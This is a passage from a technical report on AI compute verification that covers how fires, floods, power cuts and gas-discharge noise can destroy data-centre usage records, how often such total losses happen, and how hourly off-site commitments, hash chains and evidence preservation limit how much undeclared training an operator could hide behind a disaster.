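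The white paper *Leise Löschung* (2022) from Siemens, which sells quieter nozzles, rules out air pressure and cooling as likely causes of disk problems during a gas discharge. Siemens put disks under far more pressure than a discharge produces and saw no effect, and it found that the gas cools the room by only a few degrees. Noise slowed some disks at levels below 110 decibels, and most had trouble at around 120. Siemens warns of physical damage above 140 decibels, a level that occurs in the direct jet from a standard nozzle.

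A disk can stop working without losing its data. Siemens also set off real gas systems beside working disks. The noise disrupted the disks, but none lost data or suffered permanent damage. Those were Siemens' own systems, however, and the discharges in Bucharest and near Stockholm did destroy disks. In *Performance of Hard Disk Drives in High Noise Environments*, Dutta (2017) played noise of 80 to 130 decibels at 14 hard disks and found that some slowed down at only 85 decibels. To avoid breaking a disk, Dutta moved on to another pitch once it had dropped to half its normal speed, so the experiment can't show what share would have failed permanently.

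Storage systems usually spread data over several disks to survive the failure of one. Siemens warns that such a system may behave unpredictably if many disks go offline at the same time. The data can then become inconsistent even if most disks later restart, and a specialist may need to rebuild it from the individual disks.

A gas discharge can also stop a data centre by shutting off its cooling. In September 2017, gas escaped during routine maintenance at a Microsoft data centre in Europe, and the air-handling units switched off automatically. *How a Fire Alarm Caused a Glitch for Microsoft's Azure Cloud* (Darrow, 2017) reports that some customers lost access to services for seven hours. An event like this can explain hours of downtime, but it is a poor explanation for a missing archive.

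#### What to check when disks fail and processors do not

After a loud discharge of extinguishing gas, a verifier should expect to find failed hard disks but working processors. Most SSDs should also survive, because they have no moving parts. The fire-protection supplier Saval describes them as far less susceptible than hard disks in *Blowing off extinguishing gas can affect hard disks*.

Whether noise from a discharge plausibly explains a loss therefore depends on the type of drive. Hard disks are cheaper per gigabyte, and the 2025 review by Zheng and colleagues describes them as well suited to archives and bulk storage. An operator will probably keep its bulky training transcripts on hard disks and its small, frequently updated logs on SSDs. A discharge could plausibly destroy the transcripts and spare the logs. If the operator says it lost the logs on its SSDs while the hard disks in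 the same rack still work, noise is an unlikely cause.

Disk errors should also begin around the time of the discharge. DCD's *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center* quotes a statement from ING that its storage began producing errors at 13:00 on the day of the test. An inspector can compare the time of the first disk errors with the discharge time on the fire-alarm panel, because disks that failed well before the discharge failed for some other reason.

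Damage should be worst near the nozzles, so the inspector needs a room plan showing the nozzles and each failed disk. The gas system's design is also worth checking. In *Testing our gas-based fire suppression system*, PDC, a computing centre at KTH university in Stockholm, reports that its system released too much gas for its small computer hall, apparently because of a design error in 2003. PDC had fitted the nozzles with silencers to protect its disks. Silencers make a claim of noise damage less likely to be true but do not disprove it, since DigiPlex had also listed them among its site's protections.

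Finally, the inspector should examine the disks. Hard disks keep a health log, and Siemens found that very loud noise could leave a lasting trace as reallocated sectors, which are damaged areas the disk has replaced with spare ones. If a disk no longer starts, a specialist can open it and look for scratches where the head struck the platter. The operator should hand over every failed disk, identified by serial number, and destroy none, because some may still be readable.

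### Matching the hazard to the gap

The table's estimates are for an operator with no off-site copy. They are based on the cases above and on how storage works, so an unusual system may justify a different figure. The estimates differ most between power cuts and damage to the disks themselves. A power cut can explain missing minutes or hours of records, but hardly months, whereas water or noise can destroy a disk that held years of them.

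| Hazard | Gap it can credibly explain | Share of equipment affected | Physical traces to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood or leak that only cuts the power | Unsaved minutes or hours, plus the outage | All machines on that power supply stop; few or no drives fail | Water marks in the basement or power room; dry servers |
| Water in the server room | Months or years, if specialists can't read the disks after cleaning | Machines below the waterline or under the leak | A waterline; silt, soot or corrosion inside the machines |
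| Power cut | Minutes or hours | All machines on that supply stop; a tiny share of data is lost, and occasionally a whole drive | A drop in meter readings; many machines restarting together |
| Power cut, with records only in powered memory | Back to the last copy made elsewhere | Every chip or server that lost power | As above, with the memory blank on all of them |
| Noise of a gas discharge | Months or years, but only for records on failed hard disks | Up to most hard disks in the room; SSDs and processors mostly survive | Empty gas cylinders; disk errors starting at the discharge; reallocated sectors or scratched platters |
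| Gas discharge that stops the cooling | Hours | The whole hall may stop; few or no drives fail | Empty gas cylinders; rising temperatures, then shutdowns |

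## How often a monitored site should be expected to lose its records

For data centres that keep all their usage records on site, the evidence supports a rate between one total loss per 1,000 site-years and one per 25,000. A total loss is an accident that destroys every usage record at the site, and a site-year is one data centre operating for one year. No published statistic gives this rate. The available ones count outages, fires or news reports, and turning those counts into a rate requires the number of data centres in the world, which is uncertain.

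### Outages

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, runs the best-known surveys of outages. In 2025, half of the responding organisations had suffered an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. Donnellan and colleagues at the institute describe this as a fall in outages per site. But the survey question is about organisations, and a company with thirty data centres has more chances of an outage than one with a single site.

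Most of these outages would have left usage records intact. Only about one organisation in 20 had an outage it rated serious or severe, and those ratings measure disruption and cost, not lost data. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages from 2025, including ransomware attacks, configuration errors and a cooling failure. They mention permanent data loss in only one of the ten, the Daejeon fire.

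Power problems, which usually erase only minutes or hours of records, caused 45% of the most recent outages reported in the 2025 survey. No other cause exceeded 14%. Power's share was 54% a year earlier, but the fall may be due to chance, because only 96 respondents answered the question in 2025 and the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The six-point rise in the share caused by fire-suppression systems may also be due to chance.

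### Fires

Donnellan and colleagues also report that major data-centre fires have gradually become more frequent. They call lithium-ion UPS batteries a clear contributing factor and say rapid construction may explain part of the rise. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) counts 1,297 hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run by cloud and internet companies, nearly three times as many as in early 2018. If the risk at each site had stayed the same, the number of fires at these sites would also have nearly tripled.

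Uptime Institute's *Major data center fire highlights criticality IT services*, published after an October 2022 fire at Pangyo, South Korea, found that fires were not becoming more frequent relative to the number of data centres. The 2026 analysis gives no fire rate per site, so it doesn't show whether that has changed.

Older counts are small and rough. DCD's *How frequent are data center fires and how damaging* is based on an internet search that found 31 reports of data-centre fires between June 2003 and March 2021. Researchers confirmed 20 as real fires and could not confirm seven. Of the other four, two concerned sites under construction and two were fire-suppression incidents without a fire. Its average of 1.5 major fires a year seems to include the seven unconfirmed reports. The article attributes the lack of detail to non-disclosure agreements and concludes that the data are too limited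 for reliable statistics.

The insurance broker Lockton, in *Data centre fires*, counts at least 22 significant fires and explosions between 2014 and 2023. *Data centre fires a “significant threat”* (2023), published by pinfa, a trade association for makers of flame retardants, cites a list of 19 major fires over roughly the same decade. The similar totals only weakly confirm each other, because both lists probably draw on the same news stories.

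### How a count changed from 93 to 174

The most detailed public count comes from the Energy Incident Register, an online database of accidents at energy and data-centre sites. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the register held 93 data-centre incidents from 26 countries, dating back to 2010. Of these, 52 were fires or "thermal events", 18 of which the register classed as major. It listed eight incidents for 2024, 20 for 2025 and 19 for 2026 so far. These yearly counts are the basis for the headline of DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*.

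Soon afterwards the register added 81 incidents, bringing its total to 174. Only three of them dated from 2024 or later. In the first version, the average rose fivefold, from 3.3 incidents a year before 2024 to about 17 a year since then. In the later version it rose only twofold, from 8.9 to 18. Growth in the number of data centres could account for much of that rise.

The revision's three additions are too few to eliminate the increase from eight incidents in 2024 to 20 in 2025. If the true rate had been the same in both years, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. So something probably changed, but it could have been the amount of press coverage.

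The register depends on what journalists publish. One of its entries for electrical equipment, Energy Incident Register's *Suspected deliberate fire at Areti electrical cabin in Rome* (2026), cites a single local news story from the same day and is labelled "Descriptive, not investigative". For 53 of the 93 data-centre incidents, the reports named no equipment as the source. Reports on the other 40 most often named UPS and battery rooms (22 incidents), followed by backup generators (15).

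The United States and the United Kingdom account for 47 of the 93 incidents. Both have many data centres, but they also have a large English-language press, so a low count for another country is poor evidence that its data centres are safer. Some incidents also reach the register late. ServerNews noted that the updated register included incidents at two Yandex data centres in Russia, at Sasovo and Vladimir, but not yet those at a data centre in Kaluga and one belonging to Sberbank.

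Donnellan and colleagues collect public reports of outages but rate the accuracy of such reports as "poor". Their count rose from 27 outages in 2016 to 122 in 2025, and they warn that it does not necessarily represent the true number. For example, a fire during the commissioning of a new data centre might never appear in it. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, keeps a database of failures at grid batteries and similarly warns that many incidents never reached the news, especially before 2018.

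### From counts to a rate

To get a rate, the verifier has to divide the number of events by the number of site-years. *Data Centres* (2021), by Ash Crompton of the equipment maker nVent, put the world total at nearly 5,000 data centres, 284 of them in the UK. *Data centres and the fire hazard* (Lloyd, 2026) gives more than 500 for the UK alone. Either the UK total nearly doubled in five years or the two figures use different definitions of a data centre. If the world total had grown at the same pace, it would now be close to 9,000.

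The table assumes 5,000 sites; with 9,000, each per-site rate would be a little over half as high. The last row counts buildings that burned down. These are SBG2 in Strasbourg and the Maxnod data centre in France, which pinfa describes as totally destroyed.

| Source | What it counts | Events per year | Site-years per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute | High-profile outages from fire or fire suppression, 2020 to late 2022 | 5 | 1,000 |
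| Energy Incident Register, first version | Fires and thermal events, 2010 to October 2026 | 3.1 | 1,600 |
| Lockton | Significant fires and explosions, 2014 to 2023 | 2.2 | 2,300 |
| DCD | Major fires, 2003 to 2021 | 1.5 | 3,300 |
| Energy Incident Register, first version | Major fires and thermal events, 2010 to October 2026 | 1.1 | 4,700 |
| SBG2 and Maxnod | Whole buildings destroyed, 2014 to 2023 | 0.2 | 25,000 |

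None of these rows measures lost records. The rates for fires are probably too high for total losses, because most fires destroy far less than a building. Uptime Institute's *Fire frequency* (2021) states that staff contain the damage to a small area in almost all cases. The rate for destroyed buildings is probably too low, because an operator that keeps all its logs in one room can lose them in a fire that burns only that room, as at Daejeon. That rate also leaves out floods, leaks and gas discharges, and any destroyed buildings that international news did not cover.

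### A worked example

Suppose the true rate is one total loss per 2,000 site-years, a figure chosen towards the high end of the range to allow for unreported fires and other hazards. A verifier that monitors 100 sites for five years covers 500 site-years, so the expected number of total losses, λ, is 500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25.

If losses are independent and equally likely at every site, the number that occur follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

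P(k losses) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

The chance of no loss is e^(−0.25), or 77.9%, so the chance of at least one loss is about 22%. The chance of exactly one is 0.25 × 77.9%, or 19.5%, which leaves 2.65% for two or more.

Any one site has only about a 0.25% chance of a total loss in five years. An accidental loss somewhere among the 100 sites would therefore be unremarkable, but it would be very unlikely at a site the verifier had picked out beforehand, for example because of doubts about the operator.

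The results depend heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed rate | Expected losses, 100 sites over five years | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 site-years | 0.5 | 39% | 9% |
| 1 per 2,000 site-years | 0.25 | 22% | 2.65% |
| 1 per 25,000 site-years | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02% |

A verifier that used the outage surveys instead would overestimate the number of total losses by a factor of several hundred. A 50% chance of at least one outage in three years implies about 0.23 outages a year. If each of the 100 sites had a different owner, that would come to about 115 outages in five years, compared with an expected 0.25 total losses.

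### Why losses come in clusters

The Poisson calculation assumes that losses at different sites are independent. War most obviously breaks this assumption, as when drones disabled two AWS zones in the Gulf in the same month, but regional floods, storms and earthquakes do too. *Almost 80% of data centers constructed in natural disaster zones* (Hale, 2026) reports that most data centres stand in areas prone to such events, and sites in the same river basin can flood on the same day.

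In an invented example, the average stays at 0.25 losses in five years, but half of it comes from regional disasters that each destroy the records of five sites at once. The chance of at least one loss falls from 22% to 14%, because the losses are concentrated in fewer events. The chance of five or more rises from about one in 150,000 to about one in 40. A verifier that relied on the simple formula would treat five losses in a week as almost certain proof of foul play, even though a single flood could explain them.

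Shared equipment also links the risks at different sites, though less obviously. An operator often buys the same batteries for many sites, so a manufacturing defect would raise the risk at all of them, possibly for years. Uptime Institute's *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (2026) links the rise in major fires partly to the growing use of lithium-ion batteries, so more sites may come to share this risk.

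Suppose all 100 sites use the same battery model, and that model has a 10% chance of being defective. The verifier should expect 1.6 losses in five years if it is defective and 0.1 if it is not, so the average is still 0.25. If at least one site loses its records, the chance that another does so in the same five years is 31%, compared with 12% if the losses were independent, because the first loss is evidence of a defect.

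If a second site loses its records, the verifier should check whether the two sites share a battery model, a maintenance contractor or a flood plain before drawing any conclusion. This check is much easier if every operator has already declared the make, model and age of its batteries. Fires at two sites with different equipment in different regions would be harder to explain as accidents.

### Large AI sites

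These figures come mainly from ordinary data centres. Donnellan and colleagues say the frequency and causes of failures at large AI training sites are "not yet well understood" because most of these sites opened only recently. They think outages may be more common there because of the scale of the computing and the energy it uses.

Some large sites went up quickly, with designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining and little backup equipment, though newer ones seem sturdier. A worldwide shortage of generators, switchgear and UPS systems has also led some owners to buy second-hand equipment or parts from suppliers new to data centres. Donnellan and colleagues report that people in the industry blame this equipment for several failures.

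AI training also strains the power equipment. The chips in a training run work in unison, so their power demand rises and falls together, sometimes within seconds. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that these swings make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. It isn't clear whether this leads to more fires or only to more breakdowns. Even so, failure rates from older data centres may underestimate those at AI sites.

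A campus with ten times as many battery rooms as an ordinary data centre probably has more fires, but each fire would affect a smaller share of its accelerators. For such sites, a fire rate per battery room or per megawatt would be more useful than a rate per site. EPRI similarly divides grid battery failures by installed capacity.

A few years without a total loss would not show that the rate is low. If none occurs in n site-years, the annual rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Fifty AI sites that ran for two years without a loss would provide 100 site-years, so the rate could still be as high as 3% a year, which is 60 times the rate in the worked example. To rule out a rate above one loss per 2,000 site-years, the same fifty sites would have to run for 120 years without a loss.

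Verifiers can learn faster by collecting data on smaller incidents. Members of the Uptime Institute report abnormal incidents to its confidential database. Most are near misses that caused no outage, and Donnellan and colleagues rate the database's accuracy as good or very good. A regulator or treaty body could require every monitored site to report each battery fault, small fire, leak and gas discharge, and whether it damaged any records. Because the regulator or treaty body would know exactly how many sites it was monitoring and for how long, it could calculate a rate without guessing the number of data centres in the world.

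## Copying records off site so that a disaster erases little

A verifier can do little about how often data centres burn, but it can limit in advance how much a fire could hide. The limit follows from a simple formula:

hidden computation ≤ accelerators × useful operations per second × unreported time

The unreported time is the period for which no usable record survives anywhere. Multiplying it by the number and speed of the accelerators gives an upper bound on undeclared computation, because the accelerators may have been idle or doing what the operator says. The number and speed of the accelerators are hard to change once a site is running, but the unreported time depends mostly on how often the operator copies records off site, which the operator and the verifier can agree on beforehand.

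### How much a gap could hide

If a site has 50,000 accelerators that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second. They would need 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days, to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Unreported time | Most computation it could hide | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 7.2 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| One day | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% |
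| 5.8 days | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 520% |

If usable records are copied off this site every hour, a fire could hide less than 1% of a run at the threshold. With monthly copies, it could hide five whole runs. A forbidden run that lasted longer than the gap would also appear in the records from before or after it. Because training can resume from a saved version, an operator could spread one run across several gaps, so the verifier should keep a running total of each operator's gaps.

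The example assumes that each chip runs at 40% of the peak speed Shavit gives for the H100, which is typical of a well-run training job. That is too low for newer chips, since Shavit projects that later hardware will have triple the peak speed. Even the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Some sites are also larger than the one in the example, which would be a 50-megawatt site by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10 megawatts corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) bases some of its estimates on a cluster of 200,000 chips. If those chips were three times as fast as the example's, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in under 12 hours.

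A daily report would be adequate for the example site but too slow for the larger one. The verifier should recalculate the reporting interval whenever an operator adds or replaces chips or the rules change. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶, which the example site would take 58 days to reach.

### Linking the records together

The accelerator, or a monitoring device beside it, first signs each record with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm which device produced the record and that nobody has changed it. A signature doesn't reveal whether other records are missing, so the logging software also links the records in a hash chain. Each fingerprint covers both the new record and the fingerprint before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, uses a formula that simplifies to:

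hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two items end to end. If someone alters or removes record 500, fingerprint 500 changes and so does every later one.

The operator controls the whole log, so it could change a record and recompute the fingerprints from that record onward. *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own chained log. The chain therefore helps only if the verifier already holds a recent fingerprint. Once the verifier has fingerprint 1,000, for example, the operator can't rewrite any of the first 1,000 records unnoticed.

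To check one record against a chain, the verifier has to work through every link between it and the next fingerprint the verifier holds. A Merkle tree is quicker. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, remains. With 1,024 records this takes ten rounds. To prove that one record belongs to the set, the operator supplies the record and ten other fingerprints, and the verifier recomputes the root. With a million records, the proof needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

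After a disaster, an operator that has recovered only a few records can prove each of them separately if it still has the tree's intermediate fingerprints. It should therefore keep copies of these off site too. For a million records, they take up less than 70 megabytes.

None of this requires new cryptography. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), hash chains go back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Merkle trees already secure Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites.

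At the end of each reporting interval, the site sends the latest root to the verifier as its commitment. The verifier records when it arrives and returns a signed receipt. A root is 32 bytes, so a year of hourly commitments comes to about 280 kilobytes. The site also encrypts the full records and sends them to storage in another region.

The remote store should confirm receipt only when the data would survive a power cut there, because some drives confirm writes and then lose them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) treats the timing of this confirmation as a central design question for AI audit logs and measures the whole path from confirmation to recovery.

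### Why a commitment is not a backup

Suppose the example site burns down 20 days after the verifier's last inspection, and the operator kept no remote copy of the records. The verifier holds 480 hourly commitments, the last received within an hour of the fire. It could use them to detect a rewritten record, but not to tell whether the lost records described chatbot traffic or a forbidden training run. The unreported time is therefore 20 days, long enough for 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

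A matching commitment also doesn't prove that the record was true. *AuditWeave* notes that such a log shows only what the system recorded. If the operator lodged a false record, the verifier could find out only by examining its contents, which it can't do once the fire has destroyed them.

The verifier can reduce this risk by checking records soon after the operator lodges them. In the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier picks commitments at random and the operator must supply the originals to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the verifier. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random challenges will find at least one is:

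1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. If the verifier completes each week's challenges during the following week, a fire can destroy only a week or two of unsampled records.

Random challenges can also show whether the off-site copies work. The verifier picks an old commitment at random, and the operator has to retrieve the matching record from the remote store without using anything at the main site. If 5% of the remote records were missing or unreadable, 60 tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An operator that has passed these tests every month would struggle to explain why its remote copy failed just after a fire.

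### How often to report, and what it costs

Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations several times as often costs roughly that many times as much. They add that saving a few hours has little value if getting clarification from an operator takes days. The expense comes from the full records, because commitments are so small that reporting them hourly costs almost nothing.

Shavit's scheme gives an idea of how much data would need to be copied. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, 50,000 accelerators produce 5,000 snapshots a day. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the snapshots come to at most 400 terabytes a day. Sending them continuously would take about 37 gigabits a second, which fits on one of the 100-gigabit links that Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data centre. Saving a two-terabyte version of the model every hour for the training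 transcript would add 48 terabytes a day.

A month of both would fill 480 hard drives of 28 terabytes each, which would cost €240,000 at the €500 per drive that Cankaya and colleagues use. The accelerators would have cost about $1.5 billion at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues give. Cankaya proposes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that verification should cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The storage would remain far below that ceiling even with the servers, electricity and staff it needs.

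The agreement must also cover what happens when the connection fails. Under Shavit's rule, a chip waits for the server's acknowledgement, which leaves no unreported time, but a brief network fault could halt a run on thousands of chips. A more practical rule would let the site continue for a fixed period, store its unsent reports locally, and pause the accelerators if the connection is still down when the period ends. With hourly reports and a 24-hour limit, the example site could do at most 25 hours of unreported computation, about 18% of the EU threshold.

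### Where to keep the copies and who can open them

The second copy should be beyond the reach of any flood, grid failure or attack that could destroy the first. A neighbouring zone is too close, as the strikes in the Gulf showed, and the law already requires some industries to keep backups apart from the originals. The operator should copy the bulky transcripts as well as the small logs, since it is most likely to leave out large files, as happened with G-Drive. The remote store should also block all deletions until the verifier agrees. Otherwise an automatic clean-up script could erase the surviving copy, as one did to Bluepad's backup after the Strasbourg fire.

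The operator can encrypt the records before they leave and keep the keys itself, so that neither the storage company nor the verifier can read the records. But the remote records are useless if the only copy of a key was in the building that burned, so the operator should keep each key in at least two other places. It can also split a key among three of its offices so that it takes any two of them to rebuild it. The accelerators' public keys must also be copied off site, or nobody could check signatures made by chips that burned.

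Encryption does not protect the commitments themselves, so a verifier might guess the contents of a short, predictable record. Cankaya and colleagues analyse this risk for chatbot output, which consists of tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If a commitment covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. They recommend that each commitment cover at least ten tokens.

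A usage record that says only that a chip was idle would be just as easy to guess. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. It must store that number with the remote copy, because without it nobody can match the record to its commitment.

Baker and colleagues suggest that sensitive data could stay encrypted within its owner's jurisdiction. A state could then keep both copies of the full records in widely separated parts of its own territory and send only the commitments abroad.

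### When the feed stops early

The site should send a commitment at every interval, even if its accelerators were idle, so that a missing commitment always means something has failed. Single chips fail routinely. Using figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which would be 24 a day at the example site. A whole hall going silent at once is much less common.

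Suppose a site sends a commitment every hour and its fire alarm goes off at 03:00. The verifier should expect the last commitment to have arrived at 02:00. If it arrived at 20:00 the previous evening, six more were already missing when the alarm sounded. The fire doesn't explain those gaps unless it started long before anyone noticed, so the operator has to account for them separately.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. An electrical fault may cut the network hours before it starts a fire, and an alarm can come late, as it did after the leak at Google's Paris site. The site's and verifier's clocks may also differ, although this can't account for seven hours. The operator should be able to support its explanation with evidence from before the fire, such as a fault report to its network provider.

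An early stop is more suspicious if the feed is normally reliable. If the connection were down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons (an invented figure), about one accidental fire in 100 would begin during an outage. If the feed failed every few days, such a coincidence would be unremarkable. The verifier therefore needs a record of ordinary outages from before any disaster. Cankaya's working paper similarly recommends testing a verification system to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing in advance on a tolerable fault rate and a procedure for investigating faults.

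Separate feeds for each hall are more informative than one for the whole site. Halls that the fire did not reach should keep reporting until someone cuts their power, as happened at Strasbourg. If a neighbouring hall's feed stopped well before the burning hall's, the verifier should ask about the neighbouring hall, because an operator exploiting a real accident might claim losses there.

The verifier should investigate missing reports even if no alarm has been raised. After two missed reports it can telephone the site, and after a day it can ask for the locally stored records or send an inspector. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which the operator switches off any hardware that the verifier cannot adequately check, and continuous monitoring confirms that it stays off. Under that rule, the operator would have to switch off hardware that stopped reporting, which would resolve the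 problem while the building and its records still exist.

### The objection to data leaving the site

Many operators and governments will dislike a live connection from their most valuable computers to an outside body. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine is a trade-off between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less safe. Baker and colleagues expect that operators may want monitoring devices to have no internet connection. It would then be hard for the devices to send secrets to the verifier, or for the verifier to send a command that sabotaged many devices at once. Some AI companies also let customers choose to have none of their data retained.

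Cankaya takes the strictest position on secrecy, saying that confidential data should never leave the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form". Only commitments would leave. The originals and the secure computers that check them would stay on site, and an operator that could not produce an original would fail the challenge outright.

An honest operator that had a fire would fail under this rule. The agreement could make an exception for disasters, but that would give a dishonest operator a reason to claim a disaster. It would be better to treat a second, distant building as part of the same monitored facility, with the same guards and inspections. The operator could then keep copies of the records there without giving up control of them.

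Commitments are easier to defend. Cankaya proposes sending them through optical parts that let light travel in only one direction. A passive splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator could recompute each fingerprint and confirm that nothing else went out. Even a site with no outside connection could take part, since an official could read the 64-character root over the telephone.

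Baker and colleagues also suggest ways to store less data. The operator could keep data for only a few days, or keep a random sample that the verifier chooses without seeing the contents. Large customers could store their own logs and submit them on request. Short retention limits what a disaster can destroy, provided the verifier finishes its checks before the data expires.

#### Recording traffic at the cluster boundary

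Cankaya and colleagues would put the recording equipment at the edge of the cluster instead of on the chips. A device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would compute fingerprints of all the data passing through it. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data. The device would also overwrite details in which someone could hide a message, such as the exact timing of each data packet. Both sides could check the device's work through fibre splitters, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

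These records would be useful after a fire because they don't depend on the accelerators or the servers beside them. The operator could store the traffic in another building from the start. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs serving chatbot users at full capacity would generate up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

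That estimate is deliberately high because it assumes each token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper. Storing only the tokens, at three bytes each, would reduce the total to about 19 petabytes. Recording all traffic also has precedents. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, used 60 devices to capture and time-stamp traffic on its trading network, according to Cankaya's working paper.

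The boundary device exists only as a design, and it would record communication rather than computation. A cluster can train a model for weeks while sending very little data outside. According to Cankaya's working paper, monitoring training would require either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on its very fast internal networks. Boundary records would therefore be the strongest evidence for a site that claims to do nothing but answer customers' queries. For a training site, the verifier would still need Shavit's snapshots or something like them.

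Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run checks on confidential data without revealing it. If this data centre stood in another region, it could also hold the off-site copies. If a state refused that and every other form of live reporting, the verifier could use the formula to calculate the largest site it could tolerate. For example, if inspectors collected records only once every 30 days, a site with chips like those in the example would have to stay below about 9,600 accelerators so that a total loss of records could not hide 10²⁵ operations.

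## Confirming that the disaster happened and what caused it

When an operator reports that a disaster has destroyed its usage records, the verifier has to confirm that the event happened and try to find out what caused it. A large fire is easy to confirm. About 100 firefighters attended the Strasbourg fire, according to Claims Journal (2021), so no company could have invented it. The cause is much harder to establish, and official investigators may take years to name one or never do so. Evidence of both the event and its cause starts to disappear within days, so the verifier has to collect it before knowing whether there is any reason for suspicion.

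### The first days and weeks

The verifier's work begins when the operator gives notice or when the site's commitments stop arriving. The verifier should record the time of the notice, ask which rooms the event affected and which authorities the operator has told, and treat every figure as provisional. It can also ask for copies of whatever the operator sends to other authorities. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'activité 2021* explains that French operators must report industrial accidents to the prefect (the state's local representative) and later give inspectors an analysis of the causes. In a French data centre, these rules cover the generators and battery-charging rooms but not the servers.

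On the same day, the verifier should ask everyone who may hold useful recordings to keep them, because many video systems overwrite footage after a few weeks and network companies may keep detailed traffic data for only a few days. The request should go to the operator, the landlord, the alarm-monitoring company, neighbouring businesses with cameras, the network providers, the firms that maintain the power equipment and the fire service, which records emergency calls.

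The verifier's request for records should also cover the period before the alarm. At Strasbourg, a sensor gave its first odd reading 80 minutes before the alarm, and technicians had worked on one of the UPS units in the days before the fire. A month of maintenance and door-access records is a reasonable minimum. A verifier usually has no power over a neighbour or a telephone company, so the agreement should require the host government to issue preservation orders when the verifier asks.

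Inspectors next need access to the site, but they may be able to enter only part of it. Two investigators from BEA-RI reached Strasbourg on 11 March 2021, the day after the fire. They could enter SBG3 but not SBG2, because the fire had weakened its steel frame. Damaged lithium-ion batteries can also reignite days later. If inspectors can't go in, they can ask for drone pictures and the fire crews' photographs, and start with neighbouring halls that are safe to enter.

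Debris should stay where it fell until investigators have photographed and mapped it. The verifier will need to insist on this, because the operator wants to clear the site and other parties want particular objects. Within about a week of the Strasbourg fire, OVHcloud was handing over SBG2's UPS units, batteries and fuses, along with all its video, for examination by the police, insurers and experts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVH fire*. A verifier should get its own copy of the video before the original leaves, and a signed list of who holds each object. It should also ask to attend any laboratory test that will destroy the object being tested.

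Investigators looking for the cause of a fire mostly want the equipment from the room where it began. The verifier also needs the storage drives from the server halls, and may be the only party with a reason to keep them. StorageNewsletter's *OVHcloud to Pay €250,000 to Two Customers* reports that OVHcloud wiped servers before returning them. A general request to preserve "the scene" may not protect machines that survived, so the verifier should name the racks it wants left untouched.

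After that, the verifier mostly follows the official investigations, and there may be several with different aims. BEA-RI, which is independent of the operator and the regulator, investigates only to draw safety lessons and publishes all its reports. Police and courts look for fault and may keep their evidence secret. At the time of the Strasbourg fire, BEA-RI had no legal right to take equipment for testing, and it never saw the findings of the court-appointed experts. A law of August 2021 has since widened its powers. An international inspectorate without written rights would be in an even weaker position, so it should settle in advance whether it may attend examinations and read expert reports.

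### Evidence the operator does not control

An operator's own account needs support from people and instruments that it can't influence. Each source answers only part of the question.

| Source | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fire service log | When the call came, which floors were alight, when the power went off | Rarely identifies individual racks |
| Satellite heat detections | A large fire at about this place and time | Cloud, or a fire too small to register |
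| Satellite photographs | Which buildings have visible damage | Nothing about the interior |
| Internet measurements | When machines stopped answering | Can't separate burned machines from ones without power |
| Other tenants | Which parts of the building lost power or cooling, or took in smoke or water | Only their own rooms |
| Grid operator | Whether a fault on the public supply came first | Nothing about wiring inside the site |
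| Weather stations and river gauges | Whether a storm or flood occurred, and how high the water rose | Not whether water entered the server room |

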